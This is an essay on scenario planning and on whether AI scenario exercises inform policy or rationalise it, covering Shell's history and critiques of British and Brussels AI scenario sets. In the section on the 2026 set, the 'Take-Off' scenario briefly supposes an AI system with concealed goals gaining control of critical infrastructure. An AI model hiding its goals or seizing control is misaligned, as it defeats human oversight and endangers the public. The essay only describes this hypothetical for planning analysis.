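# When AI scenario exercises inform decisions and when they rationalize them

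## What scenarios are, and when evidence follows policy

Scenario planning helps people make decisions whose results depend on a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several accounts of how the world might develop, then consider how each of their options would fare in each one. American military analysts began the practice in the 1950s, and oil companies and state planners took it up over the next two decades. Governments, international bodies, companies and campaign groups now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence. Some want help making a choice while others want support for one they have already made, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell these motives apart.

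### Scenarios, forecasts and sensitivity tests

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to explore that future rather than predict it. A scenario set is several contrasting scenarios published or used together to cover a range of futures. A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event or value is by a given date, such as a 30% chance that British unemployment will pass 8% before the end of 2030. Once the dates have passed, anyone can score a batch of forecasts against what happened, but they can't score a scenario that way because its authors never claimed it would happen.

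A sensitivity test, unlike a scenario, changes one input to a model to see how far the answer moves. Suppose an employment ministry is deciding how much to spend on retraining, and its model assumes that AI displaces 2% of office workers a year. Running the model again at 4% is a sensitivity test. A scenario in which displacement doubles needs a reason for the doubling, and that reason will probably change other things too, such as tax receipts or wages in the jobs people are retraining for. Pierre Wack made scenario planning famous at the oil company Shell. According to Future Screening (2015), a blog on foresight, one lesson that the scholars Chermack and Coons drew from his papers is that a single variable never moves alone in the real world. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, also warn against confusing the two. Oil at $20 a barrel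 and oil at $40 a barrel are two forecasts under different assumptions, and giving each a title does not make them scenarios.

Forecasts and scenarios can be used together. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, points out that most strategies will succeed in some scenarios and fail in others. Someone then has to judge which scenarios are more likely, so the scenarios show which questions are worth forecasting. The two can also be combined in a conditional forecast, which is a prediction of an outcome assuming a given scenario or policy holds.

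The usual argument for writing scenarios rests on a distinction between risk and deep uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can put defensible probabilities on them, as a motor insurer does from millions of past claims. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. Wack gives an example in *Scenarios* (1985), the first of his two *Harvard Business Review* articles that year. Shell's managers regularly decided whether to put $5 million or $50 million into exploratory drilling without knowing what the drill would find. They coped because they had geological theory, records of similar rock structures and ways to spread the risk, but they had none of these when they had to think about the politics of oil.

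AI looks more like the politics than the drilling. Convergence Analysis notes that many of the largest questions have no agreed class of past events from which to take a base rate. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risks, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong track records) debated for months without converging on the risk from AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) goes further and treats such uncertainty as something that no amount of data or calculation can resolve. That seems too strong, because the tournament participants did produce numerical estimates, even though they disagreed about them. Deep uncertainty is a matter of degree, and whether it excuses a planner from giving probabilities is a separate question.

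### From war planning to Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew up around the US Air Force, brought the word "scenario" into planning. He wrote stories of how a nuclear war might start and proceed, and became notorious for arguing that such a war was survivable. In 1961 he left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the approach to corporations. According to Fosbrook's archival history, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), they bought it because by the late 1960s their planners suspected that their forecasts only projected recent sales, growth and energy use forward, and so left out political and social change. Kahn thought that calculation had crowded out judgment, and he offered scenarios as a way to train planners to notice possibilities that no data series contained.

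A separate tradition began in France in the 1950s, when Gaston Berger, a philosopher and senior civil servant, gave the name *la prospective* to the study of long-term futures as a guide to present action. His followers in French state planning were often openly normative. In 1971 the regional planning agency DATAR published a "scenario of the unacceptable", which carried existing trends forward to the year 2000 to show why France should change them. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related method used today, backcasting, in which planners start from a desired outcome and work out what would have to happen to reach it. Writing scenarios to argue for something is therefore not new, and readers of the French scenarios knew that this was their purpose.

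Wack was French and worked for Shell's French company, but he took his method from Kahn. Shell at the time planned six years ahead with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which assumed that current trends would continue. In-house studies of the year 2000 suggested that this assumption would fail, because oil was about to pass from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Wack describes a first experiment in France built on two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the French state would loosen its control of the oil market. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Planners now call factors that are both important and hard to predict critical uncertainties, and the two-by-two grid is still a common design. Each of Wack's four scenarios suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and the managers had no better grounds for choosing than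 before.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in London, where Wack joined the central planning group in 1971. The group wrote four scenarios for the whole company. One continued the existing plan without surprises. In another, oil-producing states tripled their tax take. In a third, the economy grew at half the expected rate, and in the last, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use them.

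Wack concluded from this that most scenarios "merely quantify alternative outcomes of obvious uncertainties", a complaint planners still quote. He called these first-generation scenarios, and thought they helped the planners learn about the system but were useless to anyone with a decision to make.

Wack wanted instead to start with "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, a flood will reach the towns downstream within days. His team looked for the equivalent in oil by comparing each producing country's reserves with its capacity to spend oil revenue at home, and found that no country had plenty of both. The countries with the most oil, such as Saudi Arabia, would soon earn more than they could usefully spend. They would have good reason to leave oil in the ground, and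 the growth in supply that every oil company was counting on would not come.

In September 1972 the team presented a new set of scenarios. In one family, supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement between the companies and the producers was due for renegotiation, and the scenarios differed in how governments and markets responded. The other family showed what would have to be true for the disruption not to happen. The most effective of these became known as the "three miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, though Shell's own staff put the chance at about 30% for any single province. Producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. And since no spare capacity would remain, there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Managers who wanted to keep building refineries and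 ordering tankers could now see the assumptions their plans depended on.

Wack's planners were advocating a view they had already settled on, and he says plainly that they meant to destroy the managers' existing view of the world. But they listed the premises of the opposing view separately, so a manager who disagreed could have picked one and defended it. The 1973 set also included two "phantom" scenarios that went against the planners' own conclusion, with the disruption coming five or fifteen years late. The planners used these to measure Shell's regret if it prepared for a crisis that failed to arrive. Regret here is roughly the gap between the result of the chosen plan and the best result Shell could have had.

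### What the scenarios did for Shell

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and prices roughly quadrupled. Business schools usually teach that Shell, almost alone, was ready. In its introduction to Wack's article, *Harvard Business Review* wrote that Shell's management was prepared for the crisis, though not for its timing. An anniversary booklet from Shell (2013) dates the company's reputation for scenarios to its 1973 set.

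Wack's own account is more modest than the legend. After the 1972 presentations, the planners thought they had persuaded a large share of the managers. Within months they found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He says the 1973 scenarios did better because they addressed the managers' deepest worries, but adds that the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. It is hard to know how much credit the scenarios deserve, because by November 1973 oil executives everywhere believed there was an oil crisis.

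The scenarios also understated the shock. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario titled "Energy Crisis". Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, says he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that events bore this out, though this is his own recollection fifty years later. The price error matters less because the scenarios did anticipate the break in demand growth, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to keep expanding its refineries. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, two former Shell planners, defend the method more generally in Harvard Business Review (2013), saying that it was never really about prediction.

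Historians have challenged the larger claim that the scenarios made Shell more successful. Fosbrook calls any direct link to better strategy or profits questionable, and cites insiders, including Jefferson, Wilkinson and Kupers, who dismiss as an urban legend the idea that scenarios let Shell anticipate the oil crises of 1973 and 1979. Fosbrook attributes the legend largely to business journalists from the late 1980s onwards, when former Shell planners had set up a consultancy, the Global Business Network, that sold scenarios to other large companies. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, admires this critique but thinks it goes too far, since Wack's papers show that the scenario work did influence the company.

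Jefferson gives what may be the most specific example of that influence. Shell's 1971 scenario work suggested that expensive oil would open the way for coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought it out. Jimmy Davidson, who had headed the planning group, later said that the scenario work had led directly to the coal and nuclear investments. The exercise informed a decision that lost money, so evidence that an exercise changed a choice does not show that it improved the choice.

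A smaller case from 1975 is more encouraging. Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because orders had picked up. Jefferson argued that customers were only restocking, used the medium-term scenarios to support his argument, and says he convinced the chemicals planners. The decision was still pending, and his argument could change the mind of someone who leaned one way.

More systematic evidence is thin. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, quotes Paul Schoemaker, a leading scholar of the field, as calling the evidence for scenarios' effectiveness anecdotal, and tries to improve on it with a study of Shell in Russia from 1994 to 2016. Shell's scenarios missed several major events there, but they prepared managers for the rising importance of gas and for a Russian government that wanted control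 of its reserves. Vecchiato credits this preparation with helping Shell become the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia. However, this is a single case, and the study relies partly on interviews with people who built and used the scenarios. Shell's Russian venture also looks less successful now than it did in 2019. Shell had already ceded control of its main Russian project to the state company Gazprom in 2007, and it left the country after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even Art Kleiner, the journalist who did most to make Wack famous, concedes in an admiring profile for strategy+business that most companies struggle to turn their scenarios into decisions.

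### Scenarios aimed at other people's decisions

After the 1972 presentation of its scenarios, Shell's managers decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and its planners visited them with forecasts of how a disruption would affect trade balances and inflation. Wack presents this as a public service that failed, since the governments reacted only after the disruption had happened.

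Turnbull, working from Wack's papers and British government records, sees more self-interest in Shell's scenarios. A report that Shell's planners issued in May 1973 urged consuming countries to save energy. Shell feared that producers would nationalise its fields and that governments at home would start to manage the market. Lower demand would weaken the producers' bargaining position and give Western ministers less reason to step in. Turnbull argues that Shell used the crisis scenario to steer Edward Heath's government towards this view, with help from oil-company staff who moved into government. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, draws on the same company archive to make the broader charge that, from 1967 on, the scenarios kept setting a harmonious world run by markets against a world of decline run by states.

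Jefferson's memoir complicates this. In 1974 the two scenarios were "A New Belle Epoque" and a "World of Internal Contradictions". Wack and Ted Newland, who had developed Shell's scenario method together, took the cheerful first one seriously, but most of the team saw little reason for its optimism. Even if the scenarios were propaganda for the market, most of the team that produced them did not expect the market's version to come true. This does not quite answer Andersson, because a pair of stories that always links state intervention with decline will push readers away from intervention, whichever story its authors think more likely.

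British critics later called this kind of evidence "policy-based evidence". Tony Blair's government, elected in 1997, had promised "evidence-based policy", and scientists began to complain that they were seeing the reverse. In 2004 the epidemiologist Michael Marmot published an article about alcohol policy in the *British Medical Journal*, titled "Evidence based policy or policy based evidence?" A working group he had chaired for the Academy of Medical Sciences had concluded that the harm from alcohol rises with a country's total consumption, and that controlling price and availability is the best way to reduce it. The government's new alcohol strategy relied mainly on education and cooperation with the drinks industry. Marmot suspected that people's willingness to act was shaping how they read the evidence, when it should have been the other way round.

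Two years later the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used the phrase in a report on scientific advice and risk. It told ministers not to pick out evidence to support a policy they had already agreed, or to commission research to justify one. The committee accepted that governments often have good reasons to act without evidence or even against it, but said they should admit when they do so.

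Policy-based evidence is evidence that someone has gathered, selected or framed to support a policy already chosen. It may all be true, but people wrongly present it as a reason for the choice, when it played no part in that choice and no other finding would have changed it.

Scenarios are easier than statistics to use in defence of a policy already chosen. If a minister quotes one flattering figure, a critic can look up the others, but no table lists the futures that a scenario set left out. Its writers decide how many futures to include, what goes wrong in each and where each story stops, and they can tilt the result at any of these points without writing a false sentence. They need not be dishonest to do this, because someone who already believes in a policy can more easily imagine a disaster that follows without it than one that the policy itself might cause.

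### Who writes AI scenarios now

Most people who now publish AI scenarios write at least partly to inform decisions that others will make, as Shell did on its tour of governments. The Government Office for Science writes for policy teams across the British government, and the OECD has set out four trajectories for AI progress for its member states. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit group, wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story of a single race to superhuman AI, for the public and politicians. Convergence Analysis surveys a number of other scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek wrote three scenarios for policymakers, in which AI matches human abilities across the board in about five years, in about twenty, or not in the foreseeable future. Two legal and policy researchers, Hua and Belfield, asked how well European competition law would hold up under different paths of AI development. Anthropic,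 which builds AI models, has described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how hard it will be to make AI safe, and uses them to explain its research programme.

As that last example shows, an exercise's label is little help in judging whether it could have changed a decision. A company that sets out three cases and then explains how its existing research suits all three may have used the cases to plan the research, or may have written the cases to fit the research. The published text could be identical, so to tell which happened, one would need to know what the company was still free to do when it wrote the cases, and what result would have led it to do something else. The same goes for a ministry testing a bill or a campaign group arguing for a treaty.

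## Stating the decision before writing the scenarios

The easiest time to tell whether a scenario exercise could change a decision is before anyone has written a scenario. The people commissioning the exercise can write down who will decide, what their options are, when they will choose, and what result would make them choose differently.

Taffoni (2026), in *Rethinking Evidence Use*, describes governments that saw demand for digital skills rising and paid to train people in coding, IT support and data analysis. Generative AI now does some of that work. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to renew such courses. She writes that she will decide by 1 March, and that she can renew the courses for five years, renew them for one, or move the money to courses on managing AI systems. She adds that she will give up the five-year option if graduates would struggle to find work in at least two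 of her five scenarios. (A stated procedure like this last one is a decision rule.)

An outsider can later check whether the minister kept to what she wrote. If she had written nothing, she could have read almost any result as support for five more years, since graduates who struggle in two scenarios still do well in three others. The formal decision date can also mislead. If she promised five more years of courses in a January speech, she has effectively already decided, even though she formally has until March.

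### Could the result change the choice?

Decision theorists have a way to measure what information is worth to someone who has yet to choose. They take the expected cost of the best option on present beliefs, and subtract the expected cost of choosing after the information has arrived:

Value = minₐ E[cost of a] − Eᵣ( minₐ E[cost of a | r] )

Here a is an option, r is a result that the exercise might produce, and E is an average weighted by probability.

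Suppose a government can spend 10 to prepare for fast AI progress. If it does not prepare, it loses 60 if progress is fast and nothing if progress is slow. It puts the chance of fast progress at 0.2, so its expected loss from not preparing is 12. Preparing is the better choice because 10 is less than 12.

Officials then consider running a scenario exercise, which they think is equally likely to leave them with an estimate of 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.3, going unprepared would cost 18 on average, so they would prepare and pay 10. At 0.1 it would cost only 6, so they would not prepare. The average cost over the two results is 8, compared with 10 without the exercise, so the exercise is worth running if it costs less than 2.

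If the exercise could only move the government's estimate of the chance of fast progress to 0.18 or 0.22, the expected cost of going unprepared would be 10.8 or 13.2. Preparing costs 10, so the government would prepare either way, and the exercise is worth nothing to this decision, however much the government learns from it. Going unprepared is the better choice only when the chance is below one in six (10 divided by 60), so the exercise has value here only if some result could take the estimate below that. Even perfect foresight would be worth only 8, because the government would still pay 10 to prepare in the one case in five where progress is fast.

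Suppose, with the same numbers, that the government has already committed itself by announcing its preparations, and that cancelling them would cost 5 in broken contracts and embarrassment. At an estimate of 0.1, cancelling costs 6 plus 5, which is more than the 10 for going ahead. The exercise that was worth 2 is now worth nothing, though the scenarios haven't changed.

The estimates officials might hold after an exercise, weighted by how likely each is, must average to their present estimate, as 0.1 and 0.3 do here. So officials who are sure that an exercise will leave them more worried should be more worried already. An organiser who expects every participant to come out alarmed may have good grounds for the alarm, but is giving a briefing and should probably describe it as one.

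Few governments could give a number like the 60 with any confidence, and readers of a scenario set without probabilities have to form any new estimate themselves. But officials can usually say which way they lean and roughly what would change their minds, which is most of what the test needs.

### Options and consequences nobody had listed

Defenders can reply that this arithmetic leaves out the main benefit of scenarios. The formula takes the list of options and their costs as given, but people often run scenario exercises because they suspect the list is incomplete.

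The reply is right, as the example can show. Suppose that during the exercise someone thinks of a partial preparation that costs 4 and cuts the loss from fast progress to 20. Its expected cost is 4 plus a fifth of 20, or 8. The government saves 2 compared with full preparation, although nobody has changed their mind about how likely fast progress is. Or suppose someone notices that full preparation has a side effect costing another 3. Full preparation then costs 13, so going unprepared, at 12, becomes the better choice.

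Something like this seems to have happened at Fazer, a Finnish food company. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues report that Fazer's strategy team had seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. A scenario about how countermeasures might fail led the team to work out what would happen to the crops Fazer buys, including where they could grow in future. The article says these effects would otherwise have gone unnoticed. However, one of its four authors works at Fazer, and the article does not name a decision that changed as a result. It is therefore better evidence that scenarios can reveal consequences than that they improve choices.

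The reply can excuse any exercise, since any exercise might turn up something. A modest version of the test still applies. Organisers can say beforehand whether the decision-maker would have the time and authority to adopt a new option. Such an option has little chance if the exercise ends two days before the minister's deadline and the contracts are already drafted. Afterwards, organisers can list the options that nobody had proposed before.

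### What officials do with evidence

Carol Weiss, an American scholar who worked extensively with the US government, doubted that research often settles a decision. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she thought studies occasionally had a direct effect, but usually on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". For a commissioned study to do more, there must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, reach those people while they are working on the issue, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called this combination an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances".

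Writing down the decision takes care of the first few conditions and helps with the timing. It can't do much about political interests.

Weiss described several other uses, which later researchers commonly sort into three kinds. Officials may use evidence to choose (instrumental use), to understand a problem differently (conceptual use), or to justify a position they already hold (symbolic use). As Conaway recalls in the education magazine *Kappan*, Weiss had argued in 1977 that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find solutions.

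Surveys mostly agree with her. *Looking for interaction*, a study of Dutch local health officials, found that conceptual use was most common. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* found the same, but it also found more instrumental than symbolic use of research, contrary to earlier work. That last result is hard to trust because, as *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring research use, points out, policymakers may not admit to symbolic use or may not know they are doing it. Some do admit it. In *Reframing knowledge translation for health policy in Kenya*, researchers observed or heard about policymakers using evidence to defend decisions already made, and valuing it for that purpose because it looked objective.

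Reading a document reveals little about whether it informed a decision or confirmed one already made. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, experts wrote a guideline on controlling transmission in German schools. *Assessing the impact of an evidence- and consensus-based guideline* concluded that some federal states probably used it to confirm rules they already had, while others appear to have used it to inform their decisions.

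All of this research concerns health policy and more conventional evidence. Scenarios offer fewer firm findings, so I expect even more of their use to be conceptual.

An exercise with no decision attached can still be worth running if its organisers say that its aim is to change how participants think. But nobody can check whether it did so unless the participants wrote down their views beforehand.

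Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, splits symbolic use in two. An organisation may want to look like one that consults experts, which helps it to keep its budget and its remit (legitimising use). Or it may want support for a particular policy that others oppose (substantiating use). Boswell also suggests what an observer should expect to see in each case:

| | Instrumental | Legitimising | Substantiating |
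| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the research | What the organisation needs to perform better | Only loosely tied to policy goals | The points in dispute |
| Decision-makers' involvement | Intensive | Loose | Some, mainly in picking topics and useful findings |
| Publicity for the use of research | No obvious interest | Wide | Selective |

Boswell expects substantiating use where people disagree about a policy but accept that technical evidence should settle it, which is probably true of much AI policy. The signs are only a starting point, since Boswell developed them for the European Commission's work on immigration, a case chosen because symbolic use seemed especially likely there. Whether a government publicizes its scenarios is also a poor guide, because it may publish them simply to be open.

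### When foresight counts as evidence

Scenarios belong to a wider family of methods that governments call strategic foresight, which also includes scanning for early signs of change. In May 2026 Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni published an article in *Policy and Society* on when officials can treat the products of foresight as evidence. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary for public servants, sets out the four challenges they identify:

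- **Standards.** Foresight has no agreed benchmarks of quality, and officials who put randomised trials at the top of a hierarchy of evidence tend to trust it less.
- **Translation.** A story about 2035 does not tell anyone what to do next month.
- **Transparency.** Many users have little practice in interpreting foresight, and Taffoni's slides add that its sources, data and objectives are often unclear.
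- **Structure.** Officials lack time and money for a process that may take weeks or even years.

De Vito and Taffoni propose three conditions in response. Robustness means the methods are explicit and open to challenge, and the findings do not depend on one model or a narrow set of assumptions. Appropriateness means the exercise suits its local setting and needs. Inclusivity means organisers consider who takes part and whether the framing favours some groups over others. Taffoni describes robustness more briefly as whether something works across futures, but that could equally describe a policy, and a policy can do well in every scenario of a badly made set.

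One of their two main cases is a British project on reaching net zero emissions. *Net zero society* (Government Office for Science, 2024) describes four pathways, all of which reach the target, so the exercise could not have led anyone to abandon the target. This need not make the project a rationalisation, because the government had already set the goal and still had to choose technologies and infrastructure, and the project modelled what these would cost in each scenario. According to Morrison's blog post *The Future Isn't Evidence. Until You Act On It*, which promotes Morrison's own planning method, the public became involved in both cases only after the scenarios had taken shape.

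An exercise could meet all three conditions and still reach a minister who has made up her mind. Appropriateness comes closest to ruling this out, because in Taffoni's version it requires officials to use foresight at the right moment. Taffoni reports that they use it most when setting the agenda, less when comparing options, and often too little when evaluating a policy. De Vito and Taffoni had found much the same pattern in *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation* (2023), with many one-off exercises early in the process. Officials therefore use foresight least at the stages where there is a definite policy and someone could say what would change it. Early on, they can still name a smaller decision, such as which of several problems gets a team next year.

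Some governments now require officials to think about the long term. A 2015 Welsh law requires 48 public bodies to show that they do. In the European Union, the board that reviews the Commission's impact assessments reported in 2022 that eighteen assessments had considered foresight adequately. Rules like these probably get more officials to read scenarios. They also give officials a reason to add a paragraph about the future to a finished proposal, and nobody can tell from a count of such paragraphs whether any proposal changed.

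### Writing for a named user

Planners at Oxford's Saïd Business School start with the scenarios' user. Ramirez and colleagues advise planners to begin with that user's "ghost scenario", the future that the organisation's current strategy relies on, often without anyone having said so. The planners then write scenarios that contradict it. Wack did something similar at Shell when he listed the "three miracles" that managers' plans required.

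At Fazer, the team interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that they agreed the business held. Twenty senior staff worked on eight of them in a two-day workshop. Within two months of starting, the team had about half a dozen scenarios, some of which it later dropped. Listing the assumptions also partly solves the problem of checking conceptual use, because the list records what managers believed before the exercise.

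The Oxford approach is narrower than De Vito and Taffoni would probably like. Senior managers state their assumptions and help choose which ones the planners will challenge, so an assumption that suits all of them may never reach the list. *Looking for interaction* suggests another risk. When Dutch officials were more involved in research, they made more instrumental use of it, but also more symbolic use. Working closely with a named user makes the scenarios more likely to matter to someone, but does not determine how that person will use them.

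Unum, an insurer that sells employee benefits in Britain, came closer than Fazer to stating a decision in advance. It began its exercise in January 2025, knowing that its board expected a draft strategy for 2030 in May, and had the scenarios ready in March. Executives had mostly assumed that current trends would continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. The planners wrote three alternatives that differed in whether AI mainly displaced workers or created skilled jobs, and in how much the government intervened in the labour market. Unum had a decision-maker, a deadline and strategic choices under review, but the article does not mention any result that the executives had agreed would change those choices. It reports that the exercise gave them "greater clarity" but names no choice that they reversed.

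### What AI scenario sets have changed

Evidence of changed decisions is also hard to find in government. The British foresight organisation SOIF (2021) reported only limited evidence that foresight in governments has an impact. Britain's Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, and says that departments across government have since used them to stress-test policies and that they remain in regular demand. But neither the foreword nor the executive summary of the 2026 update names a policy that changed as a result.

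The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that scenario exercises changed nothing. Civil servants seldom publish the drafts they abandon, and a scenario might have helped stop a bad idea before anyone outside the department heard of it. To document a case, a department would have to show the policy before the exercise, the scenario in which it failed, and the revised policy. Reports that scenarios are used or in demand are equally consistent with all of Weiss's kinds of use.

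The office wrote the 2026 set for every policy area, and it encourages teams to work out what each scenario would mean for their own. Its practical advice on stress testing is to look for where a plan fails, who would lose from it, and what the team needs to start, stop or adapt today. A set written for everyone cannot specify who will take a particular decision, by when, or how badly a plan would have to fail before they dropped it. Each team has to settle these points itself, ideally before it reads the scenarios.

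The 2023 set had a more immediate purpose. It accompanied *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that officials at DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, wrote to inform talks at the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warns that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the summit, and that the scenarios may not suit every question about AI policy. The report also leaves out largely benign futures by design. That may have suited a meeting about risks, but a department that later used the set to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost would have found no largely benign future in which the money might be wasted.

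## Choosing which futures go into the set

The minister with the retraining courses promised to give up the option of renewing them for five years if graduates would struggle in at least two of her five scenarios. Whoever picks the scenarios can therefore determine whether she keeps that option. She can keep it with one future of mass unemployment in the set but not with two, even though both sets might consist entirely of plausible, well-researched futures.

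Nobody can fully avoid this problem, because there are always more plausible futures than anyone will read. But authors can choose futures in a way that doesn't depend on the policy, and publish how they chose. A British government office and a European think tank have both published how they chose, in enough detail for outsiders to check their choices.

### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how officials built the first British set in 2023. They listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They gave each group two extreme outcomes for 2030. For access, either a few large companies control the best models or many start-ups and open-source developers run their own. The five pairs of outcomes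 give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

The officials then tested each outcome against every other one, a technique called morphological analysis, and threw out combinations that looked implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting.

If officials decide at the elimination stage that two outcomes cannot occur together, they remove the 8 of the 32 combinations that contain both. The vote mattered too, since 13 candidates can form 1,287 different sets of five. Voting is also a slightly odd way to get a diverse set, because the five scenarios that most experts find interesting may be interesting for the same reason.

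The office scored the chosen scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. None scored above 3 for global cooperation, and four scored 1 or 2. The office still lists stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" policy because, it argues, problems are harder to manage when governments' responses are not global. That argument is probably right, but the set contains no future in which countries cooperate closely, so readers can't see how much cooperation would help or what drawbacks it would have.

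The office also had researchers show the scenarios to members of the public. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than capability, and they found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. Officials had deliberately left out largely benign futures, and people who have just read five troubling stories about AI will tend to put safety first, though these participants might have said the same anyway.

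### The 2026 set

For its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science treated job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and defined a five-point scale for each. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, from which the office again published five scenarios. Four of them are rewrites of scenarios from the first set.

- Slow Burn: AI progress slows, organisations adopt it cautiously, and job losses stay within a few sectors.
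- Open Frontier: progress slows here too, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones, which spreads the economic gains and also helps criminals.
- Augmented Growth: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay involved in most tasks, allies agree on safety standards, and the economy booms.
- Transformation Economy: AI reaches the same level, but firms use it to replace staff, unemployment rises to recession levels and much of the profit goes abroad.
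- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and during an arms race between the US and China a system with concealed goals gains control of critical infrastructure.

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
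| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The set usefully shows that the same technology might lead to quite different labour markets. Two scenarios are at capability 1 and two at capability 3, and job displacement differs by two points within each pair. The office says it added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This scenario also includes the close cooperation that the first set lacked.

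Take-Off is the only scenario at the top of the capability scale, and it has the worst possible scores for security and displacement. The first set had two scenarios at capability 5, one scoring 4 for safety and the other 1. The office merged them because they overlapped, and lowered the 4 to a 1 to reflect the story more accurately. The 4 may have been too generous, since that scenario included a system too general for anyone to evaluate fully. But the new set has no future in which people build extremely capable AI and keep control of it. A team planning how to share the gains from such AI has no scenario to use, and a team worried about safety can't separate the danger of high capability from the danger of poor safety work.

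Suppose the minister uses this set and counts a scenario against her courses if its displacement score is 4 or 5. Two scenarios do, so she drops the five-year option. If the office had written a version of Take-Off in which most people kept their jobs, only one would have counted against them, and she could have renewed.

She would get a different answer again if she read the stories instead of the scores. AI outperforms human experts at software engineering in all five, so coding courses look doubtful everywhere. Authors often present a feature shared by every scenario as a conclusion, but it may be something they assumed at the start. The office's first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Yet even a 1 for capability on its scale means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so no scenario could have shown anything else, and the agreement of the five is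 not evidence for the finding. The finding is almost certainly true, and the office cites good evidence for it from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In METR's data, the length of software task that models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

Both British sets leave out new policies from the UK government. This is sensible, because a team testing a licensing law needs a future that doesn't already have one. But the team is then comparing its law with doing nothing, and the office itself said of the first set that nobody could plausibly imagine the government doing nothing until 2030. Most policies look good by that comparison, so a harder and more useful test is against the next-best policy. The exclusion is also incomplete. In Augmented Growth, Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have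 already agreed on shared safety standards, so a team can't use that scenario to test whether Britain should seek them.

Users can narrow a set further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the question for the health system was how to deploy advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That assumption may be reasonable given METR's figures. But in both of the scenarios it dropped, public attitudes keep AI out of some uses in healthcare. If the department were to train fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read the scans, it would regret that decision most in those two scenarios.

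### Was rapid transformation a finding?

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents a set from a Brussels think tank, built for readers around two questions. One is whether AI that automates research leads to fast progress or whether progress is gradual, and the other is whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. The five scenarios are:

- Plateau: AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.
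- Big AI: a few companies sell capable AI agents and come to dominate the market.
- Diplomacy: a serious AI incident slows the training of larger models.
- Arms Race: the US and China back rival national efforts.
- Take-off: AI speeds up its own development until it far exceeds human researchers.

Each has two endings, so there are ten futures in all.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* draws lessons from the whole set of scenarios. It predicts rapid transformation "regardless of specific AI capabilities assumed" and concludes that governments need more technical expertise, faster policy processes and better foresight.

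Rapid transformation counts as a finding only if the scenarios could have come out otherwise, and one of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, Plateau, did. There the Centre assumes that adoption is incremental and that businesses take years to build AI into complex processes. In the ending called "A bright winter", investors lose interest, AI becomes an ordinary tool, and most people have time to adapt. The claim about rapid transformation therefore overstates what the Centre's set contains.

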